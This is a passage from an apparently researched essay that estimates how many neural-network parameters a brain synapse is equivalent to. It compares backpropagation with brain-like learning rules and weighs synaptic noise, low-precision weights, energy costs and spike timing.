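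Weight Mirror and Kolen-Pollack both start with random feedback weights and train them to align with the forward weights. A Weight Mirror network alternates between learning the task as usual and a second mode, in which a layer fires at random and each feedback synapse strengthens when the neurons at its two ends are active together. The stronger the forward connection, the more often this happens, so the feedback weight gradually becomes proportional to the forward weight. Akrout and colleagues suggest that the random mode could correspond to sleep.

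Kolen-Pollack needs no separate mode. The forward and feedback synapses each calculate the same change from signals that reach them, and both also lose a small fraction of their strength at every step. If the forward weight starts at 3, the feedback weight starts at 1, and both decay by 1% per step, the shared changes do not affect the gap of 2 between them, but the decay shrinks it to 0.73 after 100 steps and 0.013 after 500.

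These results largely remove the weight transport problem as a reason to expect brains to learn badly, but they are weaker evidence on the other problems. The networks kept convolution, which brains cannot copy, and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its values across many pictures at once. Errors also travelled along their own pathway and did not disturb the forward activity. Akrout and colleagues say a more brain-like version would have to replace both convolution and batch normalisation, and they did not test one on ImageNet.

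The separate mode may not be necessary either. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, estimated the feedback weights from the random fluctuations that the network's units already need to function. The networks came within two percentage points of backpropagation, but only on a subset of a handwritten-digit dataset and with at most four hidden layers, a scale at which feedback alignment also looked good.

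### A scaling law without backpropagation

Results at one or two network sizes can show a gap, but measuring how fast it grows takes a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) fitted what they say was the first scaling law for an alternative to backpropagation. The alternative was direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random weights, so the layers can be updated in parallel.

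Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, had reported results close to backpropagation's on several tasks, from recommendation to language processing. They found a larger gap in Transformers, the design behind most language models, but attributed it to common practices that needed rethinking. Launay also worked on the 2022 study, which set out to show that direct feedback alignment would reach a lower loss than backpropagation for the same compute.

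The team trained language models with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of English web text. They tuned the training settings separately for each method. They also trained some models in which only the top layer learned, to check whether direct feedback alignment was teaching the lower layers anything. They then fitted the best loss at each compute budget to a curve proportional to C^(−α), where C is the training compute. The exponent α was 0.071 for backpropagation, 0.040 for direct feedback alignment and 0.019 for training only the top layer.

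To multiply the loss by 0.9, compute has to rise by a factor of (1/0.9)^(1/α):

- Backpropagation: (1/0.9)^(1/0.071), or about 4.4 times the compute.
- Direct feedback alignment: (1/0.9)^(1/0.040), or about 14 times.
- Top layer only: (1/0.9)^(1/0.019), or about 260 times.

To cut the loss by 20%, backpropagation needs about 23 times the compute and direct feedback alignment about 265 times. For each tenfold increase in backpropagation's compute, direct feedback alignment needs about a 60-fold increase to reduce the loss by the same proportion (10^(0.071/0.040) ≈ 60).

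Filipovich and colleagues found no compute budget at which direct feedback alignment was the better choice. Backpropagation takes about 6 × N × D FLOP for N parameters and D tokens, split equally between running the model forwards, sending errors back and updating the weights. They counted only 4 × N × D for direct feedback alignment, leaving out the computation for sending errors back, even though they used backpropagation inside each block of layers to lower the loss. Backpropagation was still better when they counted only the forward pass for direct feedback alignment, 2 × N × D, as if special hardware did the rest.

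The exponents are uncertain because the models span only a ninefold range of sizes and the fitted curve has no floor. It should have one, since no model can predict text perfectly, and subtracting it would change both exponents. The constants printed next to the exponents can't be right either, because in the paper's formula they give direct feedback alignment the lower loss. Without correct constants, the exponents show how fast the gap widens but not how large it is at a given size. The study also tested only one rule, whose random feedback is much cruder than the feedback Weight Mirror learns.

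### The best results by 2026

In an August 2026 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad collected the strongest result they could find for each family of learning rules. The table below uses their results and adds one newer entry. The Weight Mirror figures match the original paper, but the other figures from the survey are second-hand. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

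| Rule | Hardest test | Correct | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment (two sets of feedback weights in a row) | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment (October 2026) | ImageNet, small Transformer | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Forward-Forward (each layer has its own goal) | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2%, with a standard ResNet-50 |
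| Equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | about 0.6 points higher |
| Predictive coding | Tiny ImageNet, about 15 layers | close to backpropagation | no full ImageNet result |
| Dendritic localised learning | CIFAR and small parts of ImageNet | competitive | no full ImageNet result |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | Handwritten digits | 95% | about 97–98% |

Rules that deliver an accurate error signal to every layer do nearly as well as backpropagation on ImageNet. Rules that use only local signals either do much worse or have not been tested on full ImageNet. Researchers have used equilibrium propagation to train networks on a version of ImageNet with images only 32 pixels wide. Predictive coding can match backpropagation on small networks, but the variant that comes closest to backpropagation's gradient takes about 100 times as much compute.

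Al Mubasher and Awad set a similar threshold. They say they would change their view if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or in a GPT-style language model, with similar training compute. They found no such result. Their table puts sign-symmetry within a few percent of backpropagation, which is a little optimistic, since Akrout and colleagues found a gap of about ten points with ResNet-50.

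In *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) report closing a large part of the gap for direct feedback alignment. They adjust the feedback weights during training so that the weights point more nearly along the true gradient. In very deep networks their method drifts, and they correct it with an occasional step of ordinary backpropagation.

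*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer a small side network that learns to predict the final answer from that layer's activity. The side network's slopes convert the error at the output into an error for the layer. This raised ResNet-32's accuracy on ImageNet from 44.2% to 61.3%, compared with 69.2% for backpropagation. The small Transformer in the table got 0.7% right with ordinary direct feedback alignment.

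However, Lin and colleagues divided both ImageNet networks into three modules and ran backpropagation inside each one. Their smaller tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, show how much this helps. ResNet-32 got 68.0% right with backpropagation. With the new rule, it got 55.4% when split into four modules and 50.5% when every layer was its own module. AlexNet, a much shallower network, did about as well with the new rule (61.7%) as with backpropagation (61.3%). So the gap still grows with depth, and backpropagation accounts for part of the success on ImageNet.

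### Are the rules worse, or does everything else favour backpropagation?

Researchers have spent decades choosing network designs, training settings and chips that work well with backpropagation, so a rule that does badly under those conditions may not be a bad rule. Al Mubasher and Awad connect this to the "hardware lottery", Hooker's argument that an idea's success depends as much on the available hardware as on its merit. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large blocks of numbers in step, as backpropagation requires, but poor at the scattered, unsynchronised updates of local rules.

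Hardware affects the resources needed to run a rule but has much less effect on how good the trained network is, since a network with the same weights, examples and updates would reach the same error on a slower chip. Direct feedback alignment is also not slow. Lin and colleagues estimate that when the modules run in parallel, the backward computation for ResNet-32 takes 0.78 milliseconds per step with their rule and 3.45 with backpropagation, though their rule was less accurate.

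The hardware objection is stronger for rules in which a network has to settle before it learns. A digital chip simulates the settling step by step, which probably accounts for much of the hundredfold increase in compute that predictive coding requires. A physical circuit, or a brain, would settle by itself. The extra compute is therefore a poor guide to how many synapses a brain needs, though it has probably kept researchers from trying predictive coding at a larger scale.

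Neuromorphic chips, which keep each synapse's strength next to the circuits that use it, should remove the handicap for local rules. Some, such as Intel's Loihi, can already learn on the chip. But Al Mubasher and Awad report that engineers still train large spiking networks on graphics processors with a form of backpropagation, then transfer them to neuromorphic chips. Suitable hardware has existed for years but hasn't led to a local rule that scales, although far fewer people have worked on local rules than on backpropagation.

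Network design is harder to rule out. Akrout and colleagues found that moving the normalisation step to a different place in the network lowered sign-symmetry's error by 1 to 1.5 points and made little difference to the other methods. A design choice can therefore favour one rule, but this improvement is a small part of a ten-point gap. Filipovich and colleagues made four changes to suit direct feedback alignment. In one, they kept the Transformer's usual activation function for running the model but used the slope of a smoother one for learning. The changes helped, but not enough to match backpropagation. Researchers have put far less effort into finding designs that suit predictive coding or dendritic rules than into designs for backpropagation, so those rules may have more room to improve.

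The best evidence that the learning rules themselves matter comes from experiments that change only the feedback. In ResNet-50, replacing random feedback weights with learned ones cut the error from 98.9% to 23.4%. Lin and colleagues improved the feedback in steps in ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 27.2% with fixed random feedback weights, 36.4% with learned weights, 40.1% when the feedback went through a fixed side network, and 55.4% with a side network that learned. The network and hardware stayed the same in each comparison, so most of the gap seems to come from inaccurate feedback.

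### What this does to the conversion factor

The ImageNet results give a rough value of k for some of these rules. With backpropagation, going from about 12 million weights to about 26 million cut the error from 30.1% to 22.9%, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.35. If another rule leaves a higher error in the same network, then

k = (its error / backpropagation's error)^(−1/0.35)

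To do as well as ResNet-50 trained with sign-symmetry, a network trained with backpropagation would need only about a third as many weights, or (33.8/22.9)^(−1/0.35). ResNet-50 with sign-symmetry did make more mistakes than ResNet-18 with backpropagation, which has fewer than half the weights. For Weight Mirror, the fraction is about 0.9, which, within the margins of error, is indistinguishable from 1. Applying the same exponent to the October 2026 results gives about a half for nonlinear direct feedback alignment and a little under a fifth for ordinary direct feedback alignment.

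These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The scaling exponent comes from only two networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which differ in design as well as size, so it is unreliable. If the true exponent were half as large, the figure for sign-symmetry would fall from a third to a ninth. The figures also leave out feedback synapses, which alone could bring k down to about a half.

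In language models, small differences in loss correspond to larger differences in scale. With backpropagation's compute exponent of 0.071, a rule that leaves the loss 10% higher wastes almost three quarters of its compute, so k for compute is about 0.26. If the rule also has a lower exponent, k keeps falling as the system grows. Suppose direct feedback alignment and backpropagation performed equally well at some small compute budget. With a million times that budget, direct feedback alignment would only match backpropagation with about 2,400 times the original budget, so k for compute would be about 0.0024. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, since it comes from models that differ only ninefold in size, but it shows how strongly k depends on the exponent.

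It also suggests that the brain does not use a rule that bad. At an exponent of 0.040, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 9%, compared with 15% for backpropagation. Brains use a lot of energy, so large human brains would have been less likely to evolve if extra size helped so little. This is weak evidence, since even a small improvement might help an animal a lot. The ImageNet results for plain feedback alignment are more direct evidence. Doubling the size of that network did not lower its error at all, so a brain that learned this way could not have compensated with more synapses.

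That leaves two explanations of how people learn as well as they do with 100 trillion synapses or more. One is that the brain's error signals are accurate, in which case the learning rule on its own would leave k close to 1, or about a half after counting feedback connections. The other is that the signals are only roughly right and the brain makes up for it with size, which partly works for sign-symmetry. In that case k might be a third or a tenth. Song and colleagues' results on small networks also allow a value above 1. Together, the experiments make about 0.1 to 1 a reasonable range for the effect of the learning rule at the sizes researchers have tried. Measuring a scaling law for Weight Mirror or predictive coding in language models would test whether that range holds for much larger systems.

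## How many extra synapses do noise and low precision cost the brain?

In the chain of three neurons, the weight from B to C was exactly 3 every time the program used it. A synapse's effect, by contrast, changes from one spike to the next, and often a spike has no effect at all. Learning also probably can't adjust a synapse's average strength as finely as training adjusts a parameter. A brain can compensate by using several synapses where a network would use one weight, so noise and low precision should both lower the conversion factor k.

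### Synapses often fail to respond

The end of an axon holds small packets of transmitter, called vesicles, at release sites. When a spike arrives, each site either releases a packet or doesn't, at random. Allen and Stevens (1994), in *An evaluation of causes for unreliability of synaptic transmission*, stimulated hippocampal slices weakly enough to study single contacts. More than half of the arriving spikes produced no response.

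The chance of release varies a lot between synapses. For the hippocampus, *Astrocytes Optimize the Synaptic Transmission of Information* uses a reported average of about 0.2. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* estimates 0.45 for the visual cortex of rats and 0.31 for that of cats, based on a model of the brain's energy use. Even a connection with ten release sites can release nothing 30% to 40% of the time, according to *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*. That fits a chance of about 0.1 per site, since 0.9^10 is 0.35.

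For a synapse with one site and release probability p, the typical size of the random variation, as a multiple of the average effect, is

noise = √((1 − p) / p)

If a synapse releases transmitter with probability p = 0.2 when a spike arrives, the noise in its effect is twice the average effect. When 1,000 such synapses carry the same message, their errors mostly cancel, and the noise in the total falls to 2/√1,000, or about 6%. Adding inputs doesn't help if each synapse has its own unrelated weight, as in a network that stores something different in every connection. The signal is then the difference between the totals for different input patterns, which grows with the square root of the number of inputs, as the noise does, so the noise stays about twice as large as the signal. To reduce it to half the signal, the neuron would need 16 copies of every connection or 16 spikes from every sender.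 With p = 0.5, it would need four.

These release figures come from rodents and cats, and human synapses may be more reliable. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) studied connections from pyramidal cells to one type of inhibitory neuron and found 6.2 release sites per contact zone in humans and 1.6 in rats. If every site released with a probability of 0.2, a human contact would fail 25% of the time and a rat contact 70%. Reducing the noise to half the signal would take about three human contacts or ten rat contacts. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reviews other evidence that human synapses are more reliable, including larger stocks of vesicles in layer 5 of the human cortex. However, most connections in the cortex are between excitatory cells, and Molnár and colleagues' release-site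 counts may not apply to them.

Release failures are only one cause of varying responses. *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex* reports recordings from neurons in anaesthetised animals played the same tone repeatedly. The total excitatory input to a neuron typically varied by about a third of its average. Some of that variation came from the neurons that sent the input, so a neuron's input is far noisier than an artificial unit's even after the neuron adds up many synapses.

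### How finely learning sets a synapse

A synapse can have a precise average strength even if its response to each spike is noisy. To measure that precision, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for pairs of synapses that connect the same axon to the same dendrite. The two synapses in a pair have had nearly the same history of activity, so they should have the same strength if learning is precise. Any difference between them shows how imprecise learning is.

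They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, from electron microscope images and found ten such pairs. They found seven more in two other rats. They measured the volume of the spine head, the knob on the dendrite that receives the synapse, because stronger synapses have larger heads. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, typically differing from their average by about 8%. Synapses from one axon onto different dendrites were no more alike than random pairs.

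Spine heads in the tissue ranged in size by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues counted how many steps fit into that range if an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a standard threshold in studies of perception:

step ratio = 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.17

number of sizes = log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

Twenty-six sizes correspond to log₂(26), or 4.7 bits. With a stricter threshold of 76%, there are about 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

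Both thresholds are generous, because an observer who is right 69% of the time is wrong nearly a third of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve and spine sizes are spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, a size carries about log₂(4.09 / (0.083 × 4.13)), or 3.6 bits, where 4.09 is the natural logarithm of 60. The sample is also small. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same hippocampal block with a method that sorts the sizes into separate bins. They found 24 sizes, give or take five, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, from only ten pairs.

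Estimates for other parts of the brain are lower. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat et al., 2022) found only five distinct synapse sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. Half an hour after strong stimulation, the number had risen to ten sizes, or 3 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) estimated 2 to 3 bits per spine across several mammals.

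The lowest figure comes from the cortex, the part of the brain that matters most for comparisons with AI. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 pyramidal cells in the visual cortex of a mouse. In 160 cases, one cell made two synapses on another. A model that divided synapses into a small group and a large group fitted the data best. The two synapses in a pair usually belonged to the same group, but within a group their exact sizes were unrelated. On this evidence, the activity of the two cells sets only whether a synapse is small or large, and the finer differences may be random drift. About 23% of the synapses were large, so a synapse's group carries about 0.8 bits of information.

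Bartol and colleagues' pairs, though, sat within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while the mouse pairs were typically 46 micrometres apart and often on different branches. Synapses on different branches can have different neighbours and receive different local signals. Wright and colleagues' experiment on mice learning to press a lever suggests that such signals matter for learning, so the finer differences could also be learned. Dorkenwald and colleagues also saw two distinct groups only among synapses between cells of this one type. The strength of a cortical synapse probably holds somewhere between one and four or five bits.

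### Comparing brains and networks in bits

At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses hold 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, makes the same calculation and notes that the largest memory among 170 AI chips and systems is 288 gigabytes, about 200 times less. But large networks run on many chips, so it is better to compare the brain with a whole network. A network with a trillion parameters has 100 times fewer connections than the brain has synapses, but the difference in storage also depends on the number of bits per parameter and per synapse.

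| Bits per synapse | Brain (100 trillion synapses) | Network at 16 bits (2 terabytes) | Network at 4 bits (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 59 terabytes | 29 times smaller | 118 times smaller |
| 1 | 12.5 terabytes | 6 times smaller | 25 times smaller |

So the gap could be anywhere from 6 to 118 times, before accounting for how well either system uses its bits. The brain's total also leaves out information about which neurons are connected. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a new synapse in the brain has many possible targets. The selection of one target from 1,000 can hold up to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, which is more than the synapse's strength holds. In most artificial networks, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, so the wiring holds no information. It is unclear how much of this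 extra capacity brains use, because a network of noisy neurons must also be able to retrieve what it stores.

Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses also gives only a rough estimate of memory. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* analyses a model of associative memory and finds that groups of synapses can jointly hold information that none of them holds alone. Bits are better for comparing hardware than for working out k, because a 16-bit parameter isn't four times as useful as a 4-bit one.

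### What precision buys

Suppose an artificial unit with N adjustable weights has to sort random patterns into two groups, and the right group for each pattern is chosen at random. If N is 2, the patterns are points on a sheet of paper, and the weights define a straight line through the centre that separates the two groups. Four points have 2^4 = 16 possible sets of right answers. As the line makes a full turn, it crosses each point twice, changing one answer each time, so the unit can produce eight of the 16.

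For any N, a unit given twice as many patterns as weights can learn exactly half of the possible sets of answers, provided that no patterns line up in a special way. When N is large, the unit almost always succeeds with fewer than two patterns per weight and almost always fails with more. More precision can't raise this limit.

A unit with N weights, each either +1 or −1, has 2^N possible settings. Each new pattern rules out about half of the remaining settings, so after N patterns about one is left. One-bit weights can therefore store at most one pattern each. Matching a unit with precise weights takes at least twice as many one-bit weights, but each takes up a sixteenth of the space of a 16-bit weight.

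Language models show a similar pattern. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training at low precision acts like removing some of the parameters. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, tested this by training models with 0.8, 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters at different precisions on up to 50 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

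effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight, and γ is about 3.3 for their best number format. The formula gives the values in the table.

| Bits per weight | Share of a full-precision parameter | Weights needed to replace one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 4.7 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
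| 16 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The 1.25-bit format was the lowest precision they trained. It stores one bit per weight and a shared 16-bit scale for every 64 weights.

If this formula applied to synapses, a hippocampal synapse with 4.7 bits would count as about three quarters of a precise parameter, and a cortical synapse with about one bit would count as about a quarter. Estimates of synaptic precision range from 0.8 to 4.7 bits, and moving from one end to the other would change k by less than a factor of four.

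Maskey and colleagues also built three models that need the same memory to run, about 7.8 gigabytes, and found that many coarse weights worked much better than a few precise ones. The models had 4 billion weights at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. By the formula, these are equivalent to about 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion precise parameters. The models scored 33%, 51% and 52% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 13%, 15% and 18% on HumanEval, a programming test. The 4-bit model did best on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 49% against 45% for the 1-bit model.

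The precision that gives the best trade-off has fallen as training methods have improved. According to Maskey and colleagues, Kumar's team found the best trade-off at around 6 bits. *QuEST* (2025) trained networks with both weights and signals between units as low as one bit, and found the best trade-off at around 4 bits. Companies have been slower to reduce precision. Maskey and colleagues report that the largest deployed models have often used 16 bits, though models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 have recently shifted to 4 bits. A hippocampal synapse would have no disadvantage in precision compared with a weight in a 4-bit network.

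The formula may not hold at the scale of a brain. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that earlier laws, fitted to integer formats, don't work well for the floating-point formats that chips commonly use, and that the best precision rises with the amount of compute. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model's weights does more damage when the model has learned from more data. A brain receives little data per synapse (about one second of experience for every 40,000 synapses over an 80-year life), so it may need less precision than a language model of similar size.

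### Learning needs more precision than running

Maskey and colleagues trained all their low-precision models with the help of a precise copy of every weight. The program rounded this copy to run the network, but applied each update to the unrounded values.

Suppose a weight can be only +1 or −1, its precise copy is 0.3, and each example lowers the copy by 0.001. For the first 300 examples, the network still runs with +1. Then the copy passes zero and the weight flips to −1. Without the copy, the program would have to either ignore every push or flip the weight at the first one, a change of 2 instead of 0.001. The blog post *Brain Efficiency* also distinguishes learning from running the network, and estimates that learning needs roughly 5 to 8 bits per parameter and running needs much less.

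A synapse might keep a similar running total in its chemistry. Bartol and colleagues calculated how long a synapse would have to average its input to reach the 8% precision they measured, counting only release failures as noise. The number of spikes is

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

| Release probability | Spikes needed | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
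| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 5.8 seconds |

With other sources of noise, averaging would usually take longer. An enzyme called CaMKII, which helps change synapses, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours, so a synapse could plausibly average for that long. If so, the size of a spine head would be like the rounded weight, and the state of the enzymes like the precise copy. However, nobody has shown that the enzymes add up anything like a gradient.

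A synapse that keeps no running total of the pushes it receives could still learn by flipping at random. If each downward push of 0.001 flips a +1 weight to −1 with a probability of 0.0005, the average change is right. Among 10,000 such synapses that receive the same push, about five flip, and the sum of their weights falls by about 10, as it would if every weight had fallen by 0.001. But the changes are only right on average, so the brain would need many synapses to share each thing it learns. Every flip also erases part of an older memory, a problem that gets worse with continual learning.

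### Why a brain would use cheap, noisy parts

Computers multiply digitally, using transistors that switch fully on or off, so noise almost never changes the result. Synapses multiply in *analog*, meaning that the amount of a physical quantity represents the number. That quantity is the electric charge that crosses the membrane, carried by ions that move partly at random.

With N ions, the random variation is about √N, so the signal is about √N times larger than the noise. Telling 2^b levels apart takes a ratio of roughly 2^b, so

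ions needed ≈ 4^b

That is 16 ions for 2 bits, 256 for 4 bits and about 65,000 for 8 bits. Each extra bit quadruples the energy. The energy used by digital multipliers grows much more slowly, since they need roughly four times as many components at 8 bits as at 4. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that digital circuits use less energy than analog ones above about 8 bits. This is a rough estimate from basic physics, but the true threshold would have to be far lower for digital circuits to use less energy at 5 bits or fewer.

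Vesicle release follows the same square-root law, so halving the noise takes four times as many vesicles, and a synapse uses energy for every vesicle it releases. With a fixed amount of energy, a brain can run a few reliable synapses or many unreliable ones, much like the choice between 4 billion precise weights and 31 billion coarse ones. If many coarse connections do more with the same energy, natural selection should favour them, which would partly explain why brains have so many synapses.

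Analog signals fade and pick up noise over long distances, so axons use all-or-nothing spikes, which the membrane renews as they travel. *Dynamic Control of Neurotransmitter Release by Presynaptic Potential* reports that neurons use only 1.3 to 2 times the theoretical minimum amount of sodium per spike, depending on the type of axon. Brains therefore combine analog calculation at synapses with digital transmission between neurons, though spike timing may also carry information.

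The brain saves even more energy by storing each synapse's strength at the synapse, where it is used. A graphics processor keeps most weights in separate memory and has to fetch them. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that fetching 10^15 bits from memory 3 centimetres away, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts, while a brain uses about 20 watts.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, assuming 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts of power. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed do fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close to that or exceed it. The brain uses about 6 joules per word when speaking, and language models already use less than that per word when a chip handles many requests at once. These figures compare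 very different kinds of work, but they suggest that the brain now has only a modest energy advantage for single operations. Its advantage in memory is much larger.

### Can noise help?

Bartol and colleagues suggest three ways in which unreliable release might be useful. First, it saves energy. Second, it may prevent overfitting, in which a system with many adjustable connections memorises its examples instead of learning the general pattern. Engineers often reduce overfitting with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network for each training example, and a synapse that fails at random has a similar effect. Third, it could provide random samples, which some statistical methods rely on. If a network gives slightly different answers each time, the spread of the answers can show how uncertain the network is.

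The evidence that synaptic noise is useful comes mainly from models and analogies so far. In simulations from *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, random release failures made a network more energy-efficient and helped it learn new things without losing old ones. Learning rules such as node perturbation also depend on random variation. None of this work includes an experiment showing that an animal learns better because its synapses fail.

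The most plausible benefit for brains is protection against overfitting, because they have so many synapses relative to their experience. Large language models need this protection less. Maskey and colleagues, for example, could use the training loss to estimate performance on new text because they had far more text available than they trained on.

Even if noise helps a brain, noise alone is unlikely to make a synapse worth more than one parameter (k > 1). Engineers can add noise to a network during training and remove it afterwards, or add it only in the layers where it helps. A brain's synapses are noisy all the time, including when precision would be better. The benefits of noise can still offset part of the harm it does.

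### The likely effect on the conversion factor

Low precision alone probably puts k between 0.2 and 0.8, based on Maskey and colleagues' formula and the estimates of synaptic precision. The lower end fits the two-state synapses in mouse cortex, and the upper end the rat hippocampus.

It is harder to estimate how many extra synapses the brain needs to make up for unreliable release. Networks tolerate low-precision weights partly because the rounding error is the same each time, so training can adjust the other weights to compensate. Training can't do this for random failures. Extra copies of a synapse would reduce the noise, but the mouse cortex doesn't seem to use many copies between the same two cells. Dorkenwald and colleagues found 1,960 synapses in 1,735 connections, or 1.13 per connection, though they may have missed some synapses outside their block of tissue. Connections onto the inhibitory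 neurons that Molnár and colleagues studied had three contacts on average. Any other copying would have to involve different neurons that carry the same signal, and nobody has counted those across the cortex.

On some tasks, the brain can also wait for several spikes instead of using several synapses. Since neural networks still learn with dropout, a brain may not need to reduce its noise to half the signal. Unreliable release therefore seems more likely to multiply the number of synapses needed by one to three than by the factor of 16 from the simplest calculation. Combined with low precision, that makes k about 0.07 to 0.8, with a quarter as a reasonable middle value. At that value, 100 trillion synapses would be equivalent to about 25 trillion precise parameters.

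This range isn't independent of the one for the learning rule. Noise could hide equilibrium propagation's small nudge, and feedback meant to make B more active is less useful if B's synapses fail half the time. The experiments that compared learning rules on ImageNet used reliable, high-precision weights, so they didn't measure this effect. If the learning rule cuts k to a third, multiplying the two reductions gives about a twelfth, but the true value could be lower because noise makes the error signals less accurate.

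## How many artificial units is one spiking neuron worth?

Comparing synapses with parameters treats each neuron as one artificial unit. But real neurons work in continuous time, the timing of their spikes may carry information, and their dendrites process inputs on the way to the cell body. If one neuron is equivalent to hundreds of artificial units, k, the number of parameters needed per synapse, could be far above 1.

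### The integrate-and-fire neuron

The simplest common model that keeps the spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the form that Al Mubasher and Awad use, its voltage V follows

τ × dV/dt = (E − V) + R × I

where dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes, E is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops to a reset value.

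Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, gives a typical neuron's resting voltage as about −70 millivolts and its threshold as about −50. If the membrane time constant τ is 20 milliseconds and the neuron resets to −70, a steady current that would eventually raise the voltage by 30 millivolts brings it to threshold in 20 × ln(30/10), or 22 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 45 times a second. A current that would raise the voltage by 40 millivolts makes it fire about 72 times a second, and one that would raise it by only 15 never makes it fire. The firing rate is therefore zero below a certain input and climbs above it, much like the output of a unit that returns zero when its total input is negative. On this reading, one neuron counts as one unit and one synapse as one weight.

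The same neuron also responds to timing. Four spikes that each add 5 millivolts make it fire if they arrive together. If they are spread evenly over 20 milliseconds, some of the voltage from the early spikes has leaked away by the time the last one arrives, and the total is about 7 millivolts below the firing threshold.

### What timing could add

In rate coding, a neuron's message is the number of spikes it sends in some period. In temporal coding, the message also depends on when the spikes occur, such as how soon after a picture appears or whether they coincide with another neuron's spikes.

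If a neuron sends one spike within a 100-millisecond window and a receiver can time it to the nearest millisecond, the spike can arrive at 100 possible times and carries up to log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Timing adds less information on average because most windows are empty. At 0.7 spikes per second, the average rate that Olin-Ammentorp assumed, only about 7% of windows contain a spike.

| What the receiver can detect | Most that one spike can carry | Average per window, silent ones included |
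|---|---|---|
| Whether a spike came | 1 bit | 0.37 bits |
| Its time to within 10 milliseconds | 3.3 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Its time to within 1 millisecond | 6.6 bits | 0.83 bits |

Millisecond timing would slightly more than double the information such a neuron sends. These figures are upper limits, and a synapse that fails to transmit more than half of the spikes it receives passes on much less. Richer signals also don't proportionally reduce the number of weights a network needs, since networks can learn even with one-bit signals.

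### How precisely the cortex times its spikes

Maass argues that the brain must use the timing of spikes because it works so quickly. People can classify a picture in about 100 milliseconds, although the signal passes through at least ten synapses in a row between the eye and the temporal lobe. A single cortical area can finish its part in 20 to 30 milliseconds. The neurons involved usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so a receiving neuron would need at least 20 to 30 milliseconds just to estimate one sender's firing rate.

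The argument works against a rate read from one neuron over time, but a receiver could instead count spikes across many neurons. If 100 neurons each have a 50% chance of firing within 10 milliseconds, 50 will fire, give or take 5, so the receiver gets a fairly good reading quickly. Sending one number this way takes 100 neurons, so a cortex that does this has a lower k.

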